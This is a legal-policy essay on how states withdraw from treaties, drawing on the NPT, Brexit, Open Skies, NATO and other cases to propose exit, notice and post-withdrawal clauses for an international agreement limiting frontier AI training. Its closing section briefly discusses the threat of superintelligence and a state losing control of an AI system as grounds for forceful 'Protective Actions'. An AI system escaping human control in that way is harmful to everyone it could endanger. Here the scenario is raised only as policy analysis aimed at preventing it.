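- North Korea's own reading is that the clock stopped in 1993 and resumed in 2003, and it left on 11 January.
- If the 1993 statement revoked the notice, the 2003 declaration could only begin a new period, and the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003 at the earliest.
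- If the 2003 declaration was not a valid notice at all, North Korea never left. Supporters of this view say that it gave no proper period and no adequate account of extraordinary events. Some add that a state should not be able to escape a breach of its safeguards duties by leaving.

The second reading seems the most natural, because North Korea took part in the treaty for years after 1993 and agreed in 1994 to remain a party. But it suits hardly anyone, because North Korea would have to admit that it was bound for three more months, and its critics that it has been free of the treaty since April 2003.

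The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives nobody the power to decide whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At a 2003 meeting of the parties, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to debate whether to put it on the table. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which it has not done. The review conferences work by consensus, and in May 2026 the third in a row ended without an agreed outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). During that conference, North Korea's UN envoy said his country was "not bound by the NPT in any case" (Gokmen, 2026, *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation*). The United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

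Much of this dispute was avoidable. An AI treaty could include the following clause:

> A Party may revoke its notice of withdrawal before the withdrawal takes effect, but may not suspend it. Any statement by the Party that it will delay or not carry out its withdrawal revokes the notice, and the Party may then withdraw only by giving a new notice and completing the full notice period. If a Party disputes whether or when a withdrawal has taken effect, an arbitrator shall decide within 30 days, and the withdrawing Party remains bound until then.

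Under this clause, North Korea's statement of June 1993 would have cancelled its notice of withdrawal, and it could not have left until April 2003. Other governments would have known exactly how long the treaty still applied, though the clause would not have stopped North Korea from building a bomb.

### Article 50 and the right to change one's mind

European judges have considered the revocation of a notice in much more detail. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member state leave two years after it notifies the European Council, which is made up of the members' heads of government, or earlier if a withdrawal agreement takes effect first. The European Council can extend the period by unanimous vote. The article does not mention revocation.

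The United Kingdom gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it intended to leave the European Union. Andy Wightman, a member of the Scottish Parliament, and several other politicians asked a Scottish court whether the country could still revoke that notice, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Council and the European Commission accepted that revocation was possible but wanted it to require the unanimous consent of the European Council. They argued that a state could otherwise revoke its notice just before the deadline and notify again to gain another two years to negotiate.

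In *Wightman* (December 2018), the European Court of Justice held that the United Kingdom could revoke its notice of withdrawal from the European Union without the other members' consent. The court reasoned that a state decides alone to leave, and that if its partners could veto a change of mind, they could force it out. It found support for this in Article 68 of the Vienna Convention. The state must revoke in writing, before the withdrawal takes effect and after a democratic process under its own constitution, and the revocation must be "unequivocal and unconditional". The United Kingdom never used the right and left in January 2020.

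By that standard, North Korea's 1993 statement did not revoke its withdrawal, since North Korea reserved the right to resume withdrawing at any time. *Wightman* is a ruling on EU law and does not apply to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its condition is worth copying in an AI treaty.

The Commission's worry about repeated notices is more serious for AI. Under Finke's terms, a state could give four months' notice, wait for the others to offer concessions, revoke on the last day and start again, without giving up any chips. MIRI's terms discourage this tactic because the state has to start disabling or exporting its chips during the notice period. A treaty with lighter exit terms could forbid a second notice for, say, a year after a revocation. An exception for a confirmed breach would protect a state that revoked its notice in good faith and then discovered another state's secret training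 run.

### Iran in 2026

No state appears to have given notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026, but Iran has come close enough to show what legally counts as notice.

In March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iranian legislators introduced a fast-track bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that its sponsor, Malek Shariati, relied on the treaty's clause about extraordinary events and supreme interests. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the new war. By September, supporters had submitted a bill to parliament's Presiding Board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The same month, the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged breaches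 to the UN Security Council, 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported for the Chinese agency Xinhua in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty.

None of this started the NPT's three-month notice period. TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* reports that on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman confirmed that the ministry had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran remained a party. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that the chairman of parliament's national security committee promised to pass the bill urgently once the state had decided. Even an act of parliament would be only a domestic step, because the notice period begins when Iran notifies the other parties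 and the Security Council.

If the state withdrew, the other parties would struggle to dispute its reasons. Attacks on nuclear sites clearly relate to the subject of a nuclear treaty, and the clause leaves the judgement to the withdrawing state. But the clause requires an extraordinary event, so one legislator's complaint that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" would not be enough by itself.

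### The order of steps for a valid notice

A government that wants its exit from an AI agreement to survive a challenge should proceed in this order:

1. Choose the ground. The treaty's own exit clause is the safest, because it needs no proof of another state's conduct. The government can also allege a breach or changed circumstances, but should do so in addition to using the clause.
2. Take the decision in the way its constitution requires. The next section deals with who has that power.
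3. Write the notice. It should identify the article, describe the extraordinary events if the clause requires this, and give the date on which the withdrawal will take effect.
4. Have the head of state, head of government or foreign minister sign it, and send it to every party and to any other body the treaty names. If it goes through a depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records, Article 78 of the Vienna Convention counts each party as notified only once the depositary has informed it. A careful government sends copies directly and counts the notice period from the last receipt.
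5. Keep every obligation until the period ends, including inspections. A training run above the ceiling on the last day would still be a breach.
6. Answer objections. If the state relies only on a ground in the Vienna Convention, it must wait at least three months, unless the case is specially urgent, and seek a settlement with any party that objects. It then needs a second signed document to carry out the withdrawal.
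7. Meet any conditions for exit, such as certification that the state's chips are disabled or abroad. Until the withdrawal takes effect, the government can still revoke its notice, completely and in writing.

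## Who may decide to withdraw

A notice of withdrawal can release a state from a treaty even if the leader who signed the notice broke national law by acting alone. Other governments normally rely on the signature.

In 1996 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso gave notice that Brazil was leaving an International Labour Organization convention on dismissing workers, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Unions sued in 1997, arguing that he had needed the consent of Congress. The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, did not settle the question until 2023.

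Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, the exception for manifest breaches of national law, deals with joining a treaty, so a state would have to argue that it also covers leaving one. American lawyers at a meeting in July 2026 thought this argument would be about as strong as it could be if an American court had ruled against the President. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises the meeting without naming the speakers.

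### The President's power to leave alone

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it leaves them. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually ended treaties jointly with Congress or the Senate. In 1846, for example, Congress authorised the President to end an agreement with Britain on the joint occupation of Oregon. President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own in 1899, and during the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to act alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

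Most specialists now accept that a US President may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval if the treaty allows withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. Supporters compare this to dismissing a cabinet secretary, whom the Senate has to confirm but the President can remove without its consent. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, disagrees. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* he proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement requires about as much involvement by Congress as joining it did. A President could then end a sole executive agreement without Congress, but not a treaty the Senate had approved.

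The US Supreme Court had a chance to decide whether a president may end a treaty alone in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had given notice that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge held that Carter could not act alone, but the appeal court held that he could.

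The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing oral argument. Four justices considered it a political question that the President and Congress had to settle between themselves. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for a court to intervene because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. He wrote that if Congress had, the court would have had a duty to decide. Only Justice William Brennan reached the merits. He sided with Carter because of the President's power to recognise foreign governments, which would not help a President leaving an AI treaty.

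The ruling came on 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty ended. A similar lawsuit over an AI agreement might just finish within MIRI's 12-month notice period, but it would probably take longer than Finke's four months.

### The Open Skies notice rule

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019, as the first Trump administration considered leaving, Congress required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four of its committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice to the other parties. The administration instead told Congress and the other parties on the same day, 22 May 2020. The treaty required six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

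If the administration had told Congress on 22 May and then waited 120 days, the withdrawal could not have taken effect before 19 March 2021. Joe Biden, who became President that January, could have revoked the notice before then.

In *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the Constitution gives the President alone the power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. Because leaving a treaty means using a right under it and informing foreign governments, the office concluded that Congress may neither forbid the President to leave nor make him wait. It also found no case in which Congress had kept the country in a treaty against a President's wishes. The office advises the executive branch on the law, and its opinions do not bind courts.

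According to the Congressional Research Service, this appears to be the first time the executive branch publicly claimed that Congress cannot restrict withdrawal at all. Earlier administrations had claimed only that a President could act alone if Congress had not objected.

The opinion also describes a 1979 dispute over a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Some senators wanted to approve the treaty on condition that the President could leave it only with the Senate's consent. The office advised that this condition would be unconstitutional, because only the President could make the judgement that the treaty's supreme-interests clause called for. The Senate never voted on the treaty. MIRI's draft has nearly the same clause, and a President who wanted to leave an AI agreement would surely cite this advice.

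### The 2023 statute on NATO

In 2023 Congress barred the President from withdrawing the United States from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act. The statute also bars spending public money on a withdrawal and requires the President to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days in advance. Marco Rubio, one of its two main sponsors, is now Secretary of State, and his department would normally send the notice of withdrawal.

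If a President ignored the statute, a court would probably start from *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is weakest when he acts against a statute, and that he can then win only if the Constitution gives that power to him alone.

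The government would rely on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which a President won on that basis. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports. The Supreme Court struck down the law because the President alone decides which foreign states and governments to recognise, a subject on which the country needs a single position. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same reasoning applies to leaving a treaty.

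Defenders of the statute have the better argument, because the Constitution gives the Senate an express share in making treaties but gives Congress no comparable role in recognising governments. The Supreme Court also declined in *Zivotofsky* to accept that the President controls foreign relations as a whole. But it has never ruled on the merits of a treaty withdrawal, and no court has considered a statute like this one.

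Finding someone with standing to sue is harder, because a President's breach of a statute is not in itself a personal injury. The lawyers at Brookings suggested Americans who work for NATO, perhaps fewer than 100 people, and companies with NATO contracts. For an AI agreement, the equivalents might be American inspectors at the technical body and firms it pays to test models.

They also discussed a lawsuit that 34 senators could bring. Because 34 votes can block a treaty, these senators would argue that the President had cancelled their power to block an exit. But they would also have to argue that the NATO statute is unconstitutional where it lets ordinary majorities of both houses approve a withdrawal.

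A suit by one house of Congress as an institution would be simpler. An early version of the NATO statute set out a procedure for such a suit, but negotiators dropped it to avoid losing the whole provision.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and 65 other international bodies and agreements, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The Senate approved the convention in 1992 without opposition, and no statute restricts leaving it, so on the usual American view the President could act alone.

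His order did not itself end American membership, because the convention requires a year's notice to the UN Secretary-General and the order defined withdrawal from UN bodies only as "ceasing participation in or funding". The UN had published no notice when Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* appeared that month. A White House official said the State Department was preparing one, according to E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*.

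It is unclear whether the department has since sent the notice. But even a notice sent on the day of the order could not take effect before January 2027, so in late November 2026 the United States was still legally a party. In practice, it had already stopped taking part in the work. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge that month's climate conference mainly by who took its place.

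No court appears to have ruled on the withdrawal. Koh told E&E News that claimants would find it harder to show standing before the government formally gave notice. Even after notice, *Goldwater* would be an obstacle, and claimants would lack the kind of statute that matters under Justice Powell's opinion. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, criticise the President's power but expect the withdrawal to stand.

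Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 approval of the UN climate convention is still valid because it authorised the President to join and did not limit him to joining once. On this view, a President who took office in January 2029 could rejoin without a new Senate vote by depositing a document with the UN. Membership would begin 90 days later, and the United States could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after depositing a second document.

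Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, rejected theories that the United States could rejoin the Open Skies Treaty without the Senate's consent, calling some legally unsupportable and others impractical (Rademaker 2021). Some lawyers at Brookings pointed out that the usual examples of rejoining involve organisations that Congress had separately authorised the President to join.

Galbraith has the better reading of the 1992 resolution, because the resolution contains nothing that makes it expire. A court might also refuse to intervene. In Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, climate lawyer Michael Gerrard said that if leaving a treaty is a political question, judges may decide that rejoining one is too.

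For an AI agreement, the Senate could settle the matter by stating in its resolution whether its approval also covers rejoining after a withdrawal. If it does, a new President could reverse a predecessor's withdrawal within months. But the country's membership could then change with each election, and other governments might keep their own chips ready in case it withdrew again.

### *Miller* and the British government's powers

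After the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, the British government planned to give notice without a vote in Parliament. Gina Miller, an investment manager, and others challenged the plan. In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the government by eight votes to three, for these reasons:

1. Ministers may enter and leave treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without a statute.
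2. They may not use the prerogative to change domestic law or take away rights that Parliament has granted.
3. The European Communities Act 1972 made EU law a source of British law, and people in the United Kingdom held rights under it.
4. Leaving the EU would cut off that source and end some of those rights, including the right to vote in European Parliament elections.
5. The 1972 Act did not clearly authorise ministers to do this, so they needed a new act before giving notice.

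Lord Reed, who wrote the main dissent, disputed the step from 3 to 4. The 1972 Act gave effect to whatever rights arose under the EU treaties "from time to time". In his view, Parliament had made those rights depend on membership, so ministers would not be changing the law by ending membership. The majority replied that Parliament had accepted changes in the content of EU law but had not let ministers remove EU law altogether.

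The fourth step also assumed, as both sides had agreed, that the United Kingdom could not revoke its notice, so giving it would inevitably end the rights. The European Court of Justice held in *Wightman* the following year that the notice could be revoked. By then Parliament had passed a short act authorising the notice.

Under *Miller*, ministers could still withdraw from some AI treaties without Parliament's approval. If Parliament had never put a treaty into domestic law, leaving it would remove no one's legal rights, so ministers could act alone. The same would probably be true if Parliament had passed a self-contained act, like the one on chemical weapons, that stays in force after the country leaves. Withdrawal would then change Britain's obligations to other states but not its domestic law.

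The model priority clause for the training limits is a harder case because, under its last paragraph, it stops applying when the treaty no longer binds the state. A minister who gave notice of withdrawal would therefore also end a domestic ban on large training runs. *Miller* suggests that ministers would need an act of Parliament to do this, but they could answer, as Lord Reed did, that Parliament had chosen to tie the ban to the treaty. Drafters should either remove the clause's last paragraph or add that ministers may give notice only after Parliament has passed an act approving withdrawal.

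### South Africa and Brazil

In October 2016 South Africa gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. The two had been in a dispute since 2015, when the South African government let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visit Johannesburg and leave despite a warrant for his arrest. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, sued because parliament had not voted on the withdrawal.

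South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties but does not mention leaving them. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that a notice of withdrawal is the counterpart of ratification and needs parliament's prior approval. The court ordered the government to revoke a notice it had already given, which it did in March, seven months before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

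This rule covers more treaties than the one in *Miller*. The South African judges based it on parliament's role in joining the treaty, so it would cover an AI agreement that gave nobody domestic rights. The case also shows the value of a long notice period, because with three months' notice South Africa would have left before the court ruled.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court reached a similar result in 2023, in a case related to the unions' lawsuit. It held that a President's withdrawal from a treaty that Congress approved needs Congress's consent to take effect in Brazilian law. But it applied the rule only to future withdrawals and left the 1996 exit in place, because undoing it after so long would have unsettled years of employment law. If a President now withdrew from an AI agreement without that consent, other states could treat Brazil as free of its obligations while Brazilian judges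 continued to apply the treaty. This is an inference, since no such case appears to have arisen.

### China

China's constitution is clearer than the American one about who may withdraw from a treaty. Article 67 gives the Standing Committee the power to ratify treaties and to abrogate them. Under the 1990 law on treaty procedure, leaving an agreement requires the same procedure as joining it. The Standing Committee would therefore have to approve withdrawal from a training cap it had ratified, while the State Council could probably end an agreement on an incident channel that it had approved itself.

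Formally, the requirement for a Standing Committee decision makes it harder for China's leader than for an American President to withdraw from a treaty without anyone else's approval. In practice, the Standing Committee follows the Communist Party's leadership, and no Chinese court could hear a challenge to the decision. The requirement may still give other governments some warning, because the Standing Committee has to meet first and publishes its main decisions.

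### Other countries

In *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, Verdier and Versteeg (2018) used their survey of national legal systems to study who controls joining and leaving treaties. Traditionally, the executive controlled both in many countries. Parliaments have steadily gained a larger role in joining treaties, but their approval isn't always required to leave one. In Germany, the executive can leave even a treaty that parliament approved by statute. Article 91 of the Dutch constitution requires parliament's prior approval for both joining and leaving.

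Negotiators of an AI agreement could ask each government to state, when it joins, who must approve its withdrawal. A withdrawal notice sent without that approval would then be easier to challenge as a manifest violation of national law. According to Brookings, the World Health Organization makes a related argument that the United States has not validly left the organization, because the American statute on membership requires the country to pay its outstanding dues first.

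### What an implementing statute can require

**Prior approval.** Congress could forbid the President to leave an AI agreement without an act approving the withdrawal. The strongest constitutional objection, made in 1979, is that only the President can judge whether events have endangered the country's supreme interests. He receives the secret intelligence and may have to act within days. But Congress also makes judgements about national security, for example when it declares war, and nothing in the Constitution's text reserves this judgement for the President.

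Congress should give its approval by passing an act. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, a procedure that let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without passing a law. A rule that let a committee or a single house block a withdrawal by resolution could be challenged on the same ground. The NATO statute also allows approval by a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is easier to defend because it copies the procedure for making a treaty.

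In Britain, Parliament can limit the prerogative by statute whenever it likes, so legislators there do not face this difficulty. The only objection to such a limit is that a later Parliament could repeal it.

**A reporting period.** Congress could instead require the President to explain his reasons and then wait before giving notice. This leaves the decision to him, but the Office of Legal Counsel objects even to the delay, because it keeps the country in a treaty the President has decided to leave. A short wait would be easier to defend. A state outside the treaty with 100,000 H100s could complete five training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 120 days, but only one in 30 days, so a court might well think 120 days too long for an emergency.

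Presidents also face few consequences for ignoring such rules. Nixon suggests that when the government reports an executive agreement late, public money for carrying it out should stop automatically until Congress votes to release it. Congress could adapt this to withdrawals. If a President gave notice without reporting first, the statute could cut off federal money for any training run above the ceiling. A ban on spending for the notice itself would achieve little, because a diplomatic note costs almost nothing.

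Congress could also write the law so that the ceiling and its penalties stay in force until Congress repeals them, even if the treaty no longer binds the country.

The main objection is that Congress may lack the power to pass such a law. If the statute depended on the treaty for its validity, as the bird protection law did in *Missouri v. Holland*, it would lose that basis when the treaty ended. Congress should therefore base the limits expressly on its power over commerce, though a university that never sold its model might still have grounds to challenge them. A President could also claim the power, as commander in chief, to exempt military laboratories.

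This option is nevertheless the safest of the three, because it does not regulate diplomacy. Even the Office of Legal Counsel distinguishes between controlling the President's dealings with other states, which it says Congress may not do, and making domestic law, which Congress may. An American statute could use all three:

> The President may give notice of withdrawal from the Treaty only after an Act of Congress has approved it. At least 30 days before giving notice, the President must report to both houses the events that justify it. The training limits and the penalties for breaching them remain in force until an Act of Congress repeals them, whether or not the Treaty binds the United States. No federal money may pay for training above those limits unless an Act of Congress expressly permits it. Either house may sue to enforce this section. If a court holds one provision invalid, the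 others remain in force.

Paragraph 2 would matter mainly if a court struck down paragraph 1. Paragraph 5 cannot guarantee that a judge will hear the case. A house controlled by the President's party would also still have to vote on whether to sue the President, unless the statute required a specific official, such as the house's chief lawyer, to bring the claim.

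## What follows a withdrawal

When a withdrawal takes effect, the state's duties to the other parties end. Its own statutes normally stay in force, it may still have its chips, and the other parties may still see it as a danger. An agreement on frontier AI would have to deal with each separately.

### Duties to the other parties

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Leaving does not affect rights and obligations that the parties had already created by carrying out the treaty, and the state remains liable for earlier breaches. If a state left an AI agreement on 1 March 2030, it would still owe reparation for a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that it had hidden in January, but a run of the same size on 2 March would not breach the agreement.

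A court may refuse to order a state to resume a duty that has ended, as the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration shows. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing a photographer. France agreed with New Zealand to keep two of the agents on a Pacific atoll for three years, but took them home early. In 1990 a tribunal found that France had breached the agreement, but did not order it to send the agents back, because the three-year duty had expired by then.

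A state that had left an AI agreement could likewise argue that nobody can now order it to delete a model it trained in breach of the ceiling. The other parties could answer that deletion would repair an old breach, whereas sending the agents back would have meant performing an expired duty. The treaty should settle this by stating that the duty to delete such a model continues after withdrawal.

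The other parties also need a court that can still hear their claims. In November 2012 Colombia gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty on settling disputes. Nicaragua sued Colombia at the International Court of Justice one day before the exit took effect, and the court accepted the case. Governments that suspect a hidden training run should therefore file their claim before the withdrawal takes effect, or the treaty should include a dispute clause that still binds states after they leave.

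Other treaty duties can also continue after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016, and in 2022 a tribunal ordered it to pay the oil company Rockhopper over 180 million euros for refusing a drilling permit. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of the tribunal's composition, not because of Italy's withdrawal. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, and in 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant. The court's judges rejected his argument that the withdrawal had ended their jurisdiction.

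Two duties in the MIRI draft especially need this protection. The first is confidentiality, because Article XV does not require a departing state to return what it has learned about other countries' laboratories or keep it secret. The second is the duty not to punish people who report violations. An engineer who had revealed her government's secret training run would lose her protection from punishment on the day her government withdrew.

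Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duties it also has under other international law. A country that left the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, would still be bound by the customary ban on using chemical weapons. For AI training, the closest customary rule is a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. This duty goes back to a dispute over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged crops in Washington State. Other governments could invoke it against a reckless training run, but no court has applied it to AI, and it requires precautions rather than a fixed ceiling.

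### National law after an exit

A self-contained implementing statute remains in force after a state withdraws from the treaty, until the legislature repeals it. A London laboratory that exceeded a statutory limit the day after the UK withdrew would therefore still commit a crime.

Canada had to take both steps when it left the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The government gave notice in December 2011, but a 2007 statute still required it to publish plans for meeting the Protocol's targets. Parliament repealed that statute in June 2012 as part of a budget act. A government that wanted its AI companies to start large training runs on the first day outside an agreement would have to pass a similar bill beforehand, which would warn the other parties of its plans.

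However, the statute may not restrain the government itself. British acts bind the Crown (the state) only expressly or by necessary implication. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown and so did not apply in state-run prisons. Unless an AI act bound the Crown, a government laboratory might be free to train frontier models as soon as the treaty no longer applied.

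EU regulations had force in the United Kingdom because it was an EU member. They would have lapsed when it left if Parliament had merely repealed the European Communities Act 1972. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 instead turned thousands of EU rules into domestic law, known as retained EU law, when the transition period ended on 31 December 2020.

Ministers later proposed that most of this law expire at the end of 2023 unless they chose to save it. They abandoned the plan in May 2023, and Parliament instead repealed a list of about 600 items. The rest stayed in force but lost its remaining priority over other domestic law in 2024. For example, the machinery safety regulations of 2008 still applied in Great Britain in August 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

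The AI Act never became retained EU law in the UK, because the EU adopted it in 2024, after the UK had left. But Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* explains that the Act covers suppliers outside the EU, so a London developer that sells a model with systemic risk in France still has to evaluate that model. Campbell makes the same point about firms in Northern Ireland in *NI Businesses May Be Impacted By Both EU And UK AI Laws*.

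Countries that stayed in an AI agreement could likewise bar models trained above the ceiling from their markets, but this would not affect a military laboratory or a company that used its model only internally.

### Does the AI Act apply in Northern Ireland?

Some EU rules still have force in Northern Ireland after the United Kingdom's withdrawal, because the Windsor Framework keeps Northern Ireland in the EU's single market for goods. When the EU amends a law listed in the Framework, the amendment normally applies automatically. A new EU law applies only if the Joint Committee, where the United Kingdom and the EU decide together, adds it to the list.

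The AI Act contains both kinds of provision. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025) took the position that six of its articles already applied because they amended listed product laws. It proposed adding most of the rest, but only as far as they set conditions for putting products on the market. Officials finished discussing the proposal in May 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026). In early August the British government had still not decided on it.

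It has since agreed. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reported that the Joint Committee adopted a decision on AI shortly before the EU–UK summit of 20 November 2026. The News' *EU AI rules to apply in Northern Ireland* quotes the British government as saying that the Act applies only where an AI system is closely integrated with a physical product sold in Northern Ireland. A smart speaker with a built-in voice assistant may be covered, according to UA.News' *Northern Ireland to apply separate EU AI rules*, which relays a BBC report. Developers of online tools have no duties under the Act merely because people in Northern Ireland use their tools.

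These rules therefore cover very little frontier AI. A chatbot offered online falls outside them, so Article 55 does not appear to apply to its developer through Northern Irish law. Whether it applies is less clear if the same model runs inside a speaker.

Northern Ireland's Assembly has some say over both routes. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, a British minister may not normally agree to add a new EU law unless the Assembly has voted for it. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the minister may agree without a vote in exceptional circumstances or if the law creates no new regulatory border with Great Britain. Hamish Falconer, the responsible minister, said that the AI rules create no such border, which would mean that no vote is needed.

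Under the Stormont Brake, 30 Assembly members from at least two parties can ask the British government to stop an amendment. The amendment must differ significantly from the old law and have a significant, lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. In August 2026 an Assembly committee considered an EU amendment that will add AI requirements to the safety rules for machinery by August 2028. The committee received no responses to its public survey and concluded that the amendment met neither condition. The Cabinet Office (2026) had told the committee that most machinery firms in the United Kingdom sell mainly to the EU and would probably comply in any case.

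A state leaving an AI agreement could negotiate an arrangement like the Windsor Framework, accepting the remaining parties' testing rules for products it sold to them. The Framework is a weaker precedent for limits on training, because it exists to keep goods moving across a land border and gives the EU no control over research in Belfast.

### Taking back equipment

The MIRI draft would require a state to give up or disable chips before leaving. The closest precedent is in the export agreements of nuclear suppliers. Since 1978, American law has required most new nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States the right to take back what it supplied if the recipient tests a nuclear device or ends its agreement on IAEA inspections.

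In September 2009 the UN Security Council supported this practice in Resolution 1887. It encouraged suppliers to require a right of return that would apply if the buyer left its inspection agreement or if the IAEA found it in breach. It also urged them to require that inspections of the supplied equipment continue after such an exit. Neither provision obliges suppliers to act. The resolution also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed before it left.

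| | Nuclear return rights | MIRI draft, Article XV |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force in many supply agreements | Proposal |
| What must go | Supplied equipment and material, and nuclear material made with them | All covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, whoever made them |
| Trigger | A nuclear test, or the end or breach of inspections | Notice of withdrawal |
| Who can demand it | The supplier | The other parties, through the agreement's bodies |
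| Payment | Sometimes; the US–India agreement requires market value | Not mentioned |

A return right is usually part of a separate agreement between buyer and seller, so it can survive the buyer's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could do the same for AI by attaching a return right to every export licence for advanced chips. This would not cover chips that a country makes itself, and China already produces some notable ones, according to Scher and colleagues.

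Return rights also depend on the cooperation of the state holding the equipment. No supplier appears to have used one to recover a reactor from an unwilling state. A research reactor that the Soviet Union supplied to North Korea in the 1960s is still at Yongbyon.

A state that refused to give up its chips during the notice period would be in breach while still a member. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, another party could raise the matter, and the state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could then order it to surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force, although the United States or China could veto any of these measures against itself.

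Once the state had left, the parties would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. This would take time to work, because AI chips last a few years and the state could finish many large training runs on those it had kept. The draft would still let it rent monitored chips in other countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could also stop these rentals and cut off the state's access to existing AI models.

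None of these measures physically removes a chip from a state that refuses to hand it over. The draft relies on Article XII for that case.

### The argument for Protective Actions

"Protective Actions" are the draft's term for measures that range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Article XV expressly keeps a state that has left open to them. The argument for them in Article XII, which If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII* repeats almost word for word, runs as follows:

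1. Superintelligence developed anywhere on earth would threaten the lives of all people.
2. States have a right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and long-standing precedent.
3. The threat is so large and could develop so fast that self-defence may require acting before anyone has built superintelligence.
4. A party may therefore use necessary and proportionate force against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if credible evidence shows that it is developing superintelligence or is about to.

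Except in emergencies, the draft allows force only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must publicly name its target and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

Experts disagree about the first premise. Scher and colleagues write that many put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they reasonably regard that as intolerable. But the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP might expose a state to attack. DeepSeek-R1 took more compute than that and has not endangered humanity. Someone can therefore accept the premise about superintelligence without accepting it about every run above the limits.

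The second premise has a legal gap. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and the main danger Scher and colleagues describe is an accident, in which a state loses control of a system it did not mean to use against anyone.

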